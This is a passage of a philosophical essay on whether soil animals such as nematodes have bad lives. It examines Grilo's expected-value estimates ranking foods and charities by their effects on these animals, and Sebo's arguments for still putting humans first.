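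The balance then depends on the size of the budget. Suppose a thousand animals die for every one that breeds. With a certain small budget, Groff and Ng's formula makes the survivor's enjoyment about seven times as great as the combined suffering of the thousand. If the budget doubles, their combined suffering becomes about 56 times as great as the survivor's enjoyment. Since nobody knows the budget of any real animal, we can't use the model to determine which result is closer to the truth. Groff agrees that such arguments are very speculative and deserve little weight.

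Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, argues that such arguments work for some animals but not others. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and has little need to protect its legs, so it may not suffer much from an injury. A baby sea turtle will probably die young, but if it survives, it may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years. Turtles that survive to breed benefit from learning through pain, and there is no evolutionary pressure to delay that capacity until after the dangerous early stage.

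Gloor also points out that some suffering works only if it continues. An animal that got used to constant hunger would stop looking for food. Other suffering does nothing useful, such as the pain from an internal parasite that the host can't remove. An animal in chronic pain can often still breed, whereas one in chronic bliss would probably neglect to feed itself. These are good reasons not to expect evolution to have made frequent suffering mild, but they don't establish that suffering predominates.

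Soil nematodes resemble both of Gloor's examples in some ways. *C. elegans* lives for only a few weeks, so lasting lessons from pain may be of little use to it. But hunger strongly affects its behaviour, and if it feels anything, it may feel hunger often. Other nematodes may live differently. In the discussion of Grilo's *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?* (2025), a reader noted that ecologists rank nematodes on a five-point scale from "colonizers", which breed fast and have populations that boom and crash, to "persisters", which breed slowly in stable conditions. *C. elegans*, the best-studied worm, belongs to a family of colonizers, which probably have worse lives than persisters, so evidence about it may not apply to other nematodes.

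Estimates of whether soil animals have bad lives reflect how little evidence there is. In *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, Grilo put the chance that their lives are bad at 58.7% for nematodes, 55.8% for mites and 55.0% for springtails. The decimal places come from a calculation, not from observations of how these animals live.

Better evidence might not settle the matter either, because two people could agree about everything a springtail feels and still disagree about whether the world is better with more springtails in it. Tomasik, replying to Groff, recommended watching animals and reading about their lives instead of relying on theoretical models. But he also believes that no amount of pleasure in other animals can outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering, and so finds it obvious that suffering dominates in nature.

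### How a slight lean becomes an enormous number

Suppose a choice adds a trillion nematodes to the world for a year. By Grilo's figures, about that many live in 20 hectares of wild land. Their lives are either all good, at +0.25 on the quality scale, or all bad, at −0.25. If both are equally likely, the expected quality of their lives is zero, and so is the expected value of adding them.

If the chance that their lives are bad is 60%, the expected quality is

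0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.25 = −0.05

With a neuron exponent of 0.5, each nematode has an expected welfare range of 5.28 × 10^-5, so the expected total is

10^12 × 5.28 × 10^-5 × −0.05 ≈ −2.6 million

With the lower exponent, a shift of ten percentage points turns indifference into an expected loss equal to 2.6 million years of fully happy human life. With an exponent of 1, the expected loss is about 140 years. The actual result of adding the nematodes, with the lower exponent, would be either about 13 million years' worth of good or the same amount of harm.

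### Grilo's results on farming and charity

Grilo applied this reasoning to food in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* (2025). Farmland has fewer soil animals than the wild land it replaces, with about 0.9 million per square metre compared with about 5.1 million. A kilogram of beef takes 326 square metres of farmland for a year, so producing it reduces the time that soil animals spend alive by about 1.4 billion animal-years.

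The next table gives the results per kilogram of food, assuming an exponent of 0.5 and that soil animals have bad lives. The last two columns are in years of fully healthy human life.

| Food | Farmland (m² for a year) | Fall in soil animal-years | Effect on the animals people eat | Effect on soil animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 326 | 1.39 billion | +0.0005 | +19,300 |
| Pork | 17.4 | 77 million | −0.002 | +1,080 |
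| Chicken | 12.2 | 54 million | −0.009 | +760 |
| Tofu | 3.5 | 16 million | 0 | +220 |
| Shrimp | 3.0 | 11 million | −0.24 | +160 |

The effect on soil animals is much larger than the effect on the animals people eat, so foods that need more land rank higher. Beef ranks highest by a wide margin. On these figures, buying a kilogram of it does as much good as 240 human lifetimes of 80 healthy years. With an exponent of 1, the highest value Grilo considers plausible, the benefit is still about 1.3 years of healthy human life.

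In *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way of increasing animal welfare?*, Grilo compared charities in the same way. People whose lives a charity saves go on to eat food that takes land to grow. Grilo estimates that each dollar given to the top charities of the charity evaluator GiveWell prevents 539 million animal-years of soil-animal life. The benefit to soil animals is 610,000 times the benefit to the people with an exponent of 0.5, and about 42 times with an exponent of 1.

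With an exponent of 0.5, the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, which Grilo recommends, does more than nine times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. Buying beef does about 4% as much good as the fund, and campaigns to move hens out of cages do about 1%. Stunning shrimps before slaughter does 0.03% as much, although it is among the best options when judged by its effect on the shrimps. Prioritizing nematodes can therefore lead to the same donations as prioritizing humans.

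The agreement depends on the assumption that nematodes have bad lives. If their lives are good, the verdicts on land use reverse, and every option in the comparison except stunning shrimps becomes harmful on balance. With an exponent of 0.5, a dollar that gives people 0.0123 years of healthy life would harm soil animals by the equivalent of 7,500 such years. Grilo accepts this and says it is easy to imagine that nematodes have good lives.

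The estimates also depend on how farmland changes nematode numbers. Grilo inferred these numbers from counts of soil arthropods in each habitat, assuming 48.9 nematodes for every arthropod everywhere, and used a chatbot's guesses about which habitats new farmland would replace. If nematodes cope with ploughing or grazing better than mites do, their numbers would fall less than Grilo estimated, and might even rise. This matters a lot because nematodes account for about 93% of the estimated benefit to soil animals with an exponent of 0.5.

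The sign can also change if some animals don't count. If only ants and termites matter among soil animals and the exponent is 0.19, campaigns for cage-free hens harm these insects about 20 times as much as they help the hens. This result follows from Grilo's figures, which imply that cropland increases the number of termites.

### Objections and Grilo's change of mind

One objection is that the argument implies we should pave the whole Earth if soil animals have bad lives. Grilo replies that the argument supports only whatever does the most good per dollar, and that campaigning to pave the Earth would do much less good than funding global health. Grilo adds that global agricultural land has already peaked, so using more of it would only slow the return of wild areas. Someone could support slowing that return while firmly believing that some wilderness should remain.

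This is a fair answer about what to fund today, but it doesn't change the conclusion about value. If the model is right, a world without soil animals would be far better so long as people could live in it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to doubt the model, even if nobody proposes paving over land. Gloor argues that even someone convinced that wild animals mostly suffer has reasons not to attempt large-scale destruction of nature. The destruction would be irreversible, its side effects are uncertain, and people should not unilaterally impose such changes on everyone else.

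A reader of *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* found it odd to show concern for some species by recommending that people eat more of other, badly treated ones. This objection is partly weakened for beef, because Grilo's figures imply that beef cattle have slightly good lives. It still applies to chickens and pigs. Grilo's model includes their suffering, but a guessed effect on worms outweighs it. People who believe that animals have rights will object to using one animal this way for the benefit of others, however large the benefit.

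Another critic, in the discussion of *Which metric would you use to compare welfare across species?*, argued that we know too little about consciousness to say anything with conviction about what it is like to be a nematode. The critic also warned that campaigning for soil animals would put people off the whole idea of animal suffering. One reply, which addressed only the second objection, was that campaigns need not mention soil animals. Someone who thinks soil animals have good lives can support planting forests, which is already popular.

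Grilo argues that ignoring soil animals until we know more doesn't make the effects on them go away, and that anyone who wants to increase the welfare of all animals has to face the uncertainty. Grilo's example is stunning shrimp, which seems only to reduce pain. If stunning makes shrimp slightly more expensive, some people may buy farmed fish instead, which takes more land to produce. With an exponent of 0.5, the effect on soil animals exceeds the benefit to the shrimp if fish replaces 0.0374% of the shrimp.

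But expected value is a usable guide only if we can estimate very precisely how likely soil animals are to have bad lives. Suppose good and bad lives would be equally intense. With an exponent of 0.5, the benefit to people from GiveWell's charities is larger than the expected effect on soil animals only if the chance of bad lives is within a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of 50%. With an exponent of 1, the chance has to be between 48.8% and 51.2%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 48% from 52%, yet saving human lives would be harmful overall in expectation at 48% and would benefit both people and soil animals at 52%.

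This makes research attractive. In the example with a 60% chance of bad lives, reducing the number of nematodes without further research has an expected benefit of 0.05 per nematode on the quality scale. If we first learned whether their lives are good or bad, we could increase or reduce their number accordingly, and the benefit would be 0.25 either way, five times as much. This assumes that research can find the answer and that adding nematodes is as easy as removing them.

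By November 2025, Grilo had come to prefer research to funding changes in land use, and wrote of having "little idea" whether such changes increase or decrease welfare. Some critics consider research on soil animals hopeless. Grilo replied that hardly anyone has tried it, so nobody can be so confident that it would fail. Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, had granted $460,000 to projects on invertebrates by then, but Grilo found none on ants, termites, springtails, mites or nematodes. By comparison, one charity for farmed shrimps received $2.9 million in 2024.

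Jim Buhler, a commenter, objected that Grilo was still too confident about how to compare species. A shrimp might matter so much more than a soil animal that soil animals' greater numbers don't make up the difference. Buhler suggested looking for ways to help that are likely to be good whatever the right comparison is, such as ones that barely affect ecosystems or what people buy. Grilo doubted that any exist, but agreed with Buhler about the uncertainty in January 2026. Grilo now recommends research on comparing the welfare of different organisms and digital systems with that of humans.

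Even if we learned how to help nematodes, we would not know whether doing so helped or harmed soil microbes, which are far more numerous. Grilo cites an estimate of 3 × 10^29 bacteria and archaea in the soil, or about 600 million for every nematode. Someone who thinks we should always prioritize the population with the largest expected total moral weight may therefore never reach one they can confidently help.

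### Sebo's reasons for still putting humans first

Sebo accepts that small animals could take priority in theory, but expects practical considerations to favour humans for now. One is tractability, or how much our efforts can achieve. We know roughly how to give more people good lives. We could also create more insects, but we don't know how to give them good lives when most die young. Feeding wild animals doesn't necessarily help either. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* explains that if people save deer from starving in winter, more deer compete for the same scarce food the next year.

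Sebo thinks small animals should count in our decisions even if we have only a little knowledge of their welfare and a little power over it, because their large numbers might make up for how little we can do. We could leave them out if we had no such knowledge or power at all. Sebo therefore wants governments to consider small animals in decisions about farming, deforestation and development, and expects them to deserve more priority as our knowledge improves.

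Indirect effects also matter. What happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist in the distant future and how good their lives will be. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and our descendants might spread happy beings, biological or artificial, far beyond it. Helping people now may therefore do more for minimally sentient beings in the long run than helping those beings directly.

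Sebo illustrates the problem and this solution with climate change. Warmer climates tend to favour small animals, partly because they can spread north and south and because some larger animals shrink. A hotter world might therefore contain more animals and more total welfare, but less welfare per animal. If the small animals had good lives, climate change could be an improvement in the short term, which would be a real case of the rebugnant conclusion. If they had bad lives, it would be even worse than we think. Sebo stresses that this is only a possibility.

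Even if climate change raised total welfare for a while, it might also make human extinction more likely, which could prevent a vast and happy future. A utilitarian could then agree with most people that climate change is bad, but for an unusual reason. Sebo admits that this avoids one surprising conclusion by accepting another, since the best future population would probably still consist of many more smaller beings or far fewer larger ones, rather than beings like us.

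The appeal to the future depends on what people will do. If our descendants spread ecosystems full of animals with bad lives, or run vast numbers of programs that suffer, human survival could make things worse by Sebo's own standard. The appeal also makes priority for humans conditional on our usefulness, whereas the duty of care that Birch takes from Gandhi lets parents put their child first even if the child will never do anything for insects.

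### Is Sebo's moderation justified?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Sebo doesn't follow his principles to their conclusion. In *The Moral Circle*, Sebo takes seriously the possibility that insects matter morally, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, and that the value of their lives adds up. If all of this is true, we should let a runaway trolley kill a human stranger instead of two ants. Yet for the near future, Sebo advises looking for policies that benefit both humans and animals, and making some sacrifices for animals while still meeting our own needs.

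Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why we should assume, on these principles, that we should meet our own needs. They argue that if fish and insects together matter far more than humans, the world is full of atrocities. They compare Sebo's advice to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves a little less often. They suspect that Sebo is partly trying not to alarm readers, but they allow that a gentle approach may persuade more people and that practical considerations may really favour moderate policies.

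Grilo's experience supports Sebo on this last point. Grilo accepted that soil animals have far more total welfare than humans and tried to act on it, but within a few months he no longer knew whether the recommended actions did good or harm. Unlike a slave owner, who knows how to stop the wrong he is doing, we don't know whether clearing a forest helps or harms the nematodes beneath it. It is therefore not timid to refuse to adopt a radical policy when we can't tell which one would help.

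The comparison with slavery fits better where people harm small animals directly and could stop. We could close insect farms, for example, without knowing whether wild mites enjoy their lives. If insects have anything like an equal stake in life, "some sacrifices" is far too weak a response to farming them.

Sebo's principles also seem to require much more research than his mild tone suggests. If small minds probably have most of the world's welfare and we don't know how to help them, learning how could be among the most valuable things anyone can do. Sebo calls for building the knowledge and political will to help them, but a society that took the numbers at face value would spend a large part of its research budget on this, far more than the few hundred thousand dollars Grilo found being spent.

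The charge is strongest in cases like the trolley, where there are no practical obstacles. We know how to save the ants, the choice is immediate, and we have no special relationship with the stranger. Sebo could still say that the stranger might contribute to humanity's long-term future, or that ants' lives may be bad, so saving them would not benefit them. But the first reply hardly applies to a stranger who is old and alone, and the second implies that it would be right to save the ants if their lives were good. Someone who is certain that the stranger should come first regardless needs a moral reason, such as a limit on adding up small claims or a special duty to other humans.
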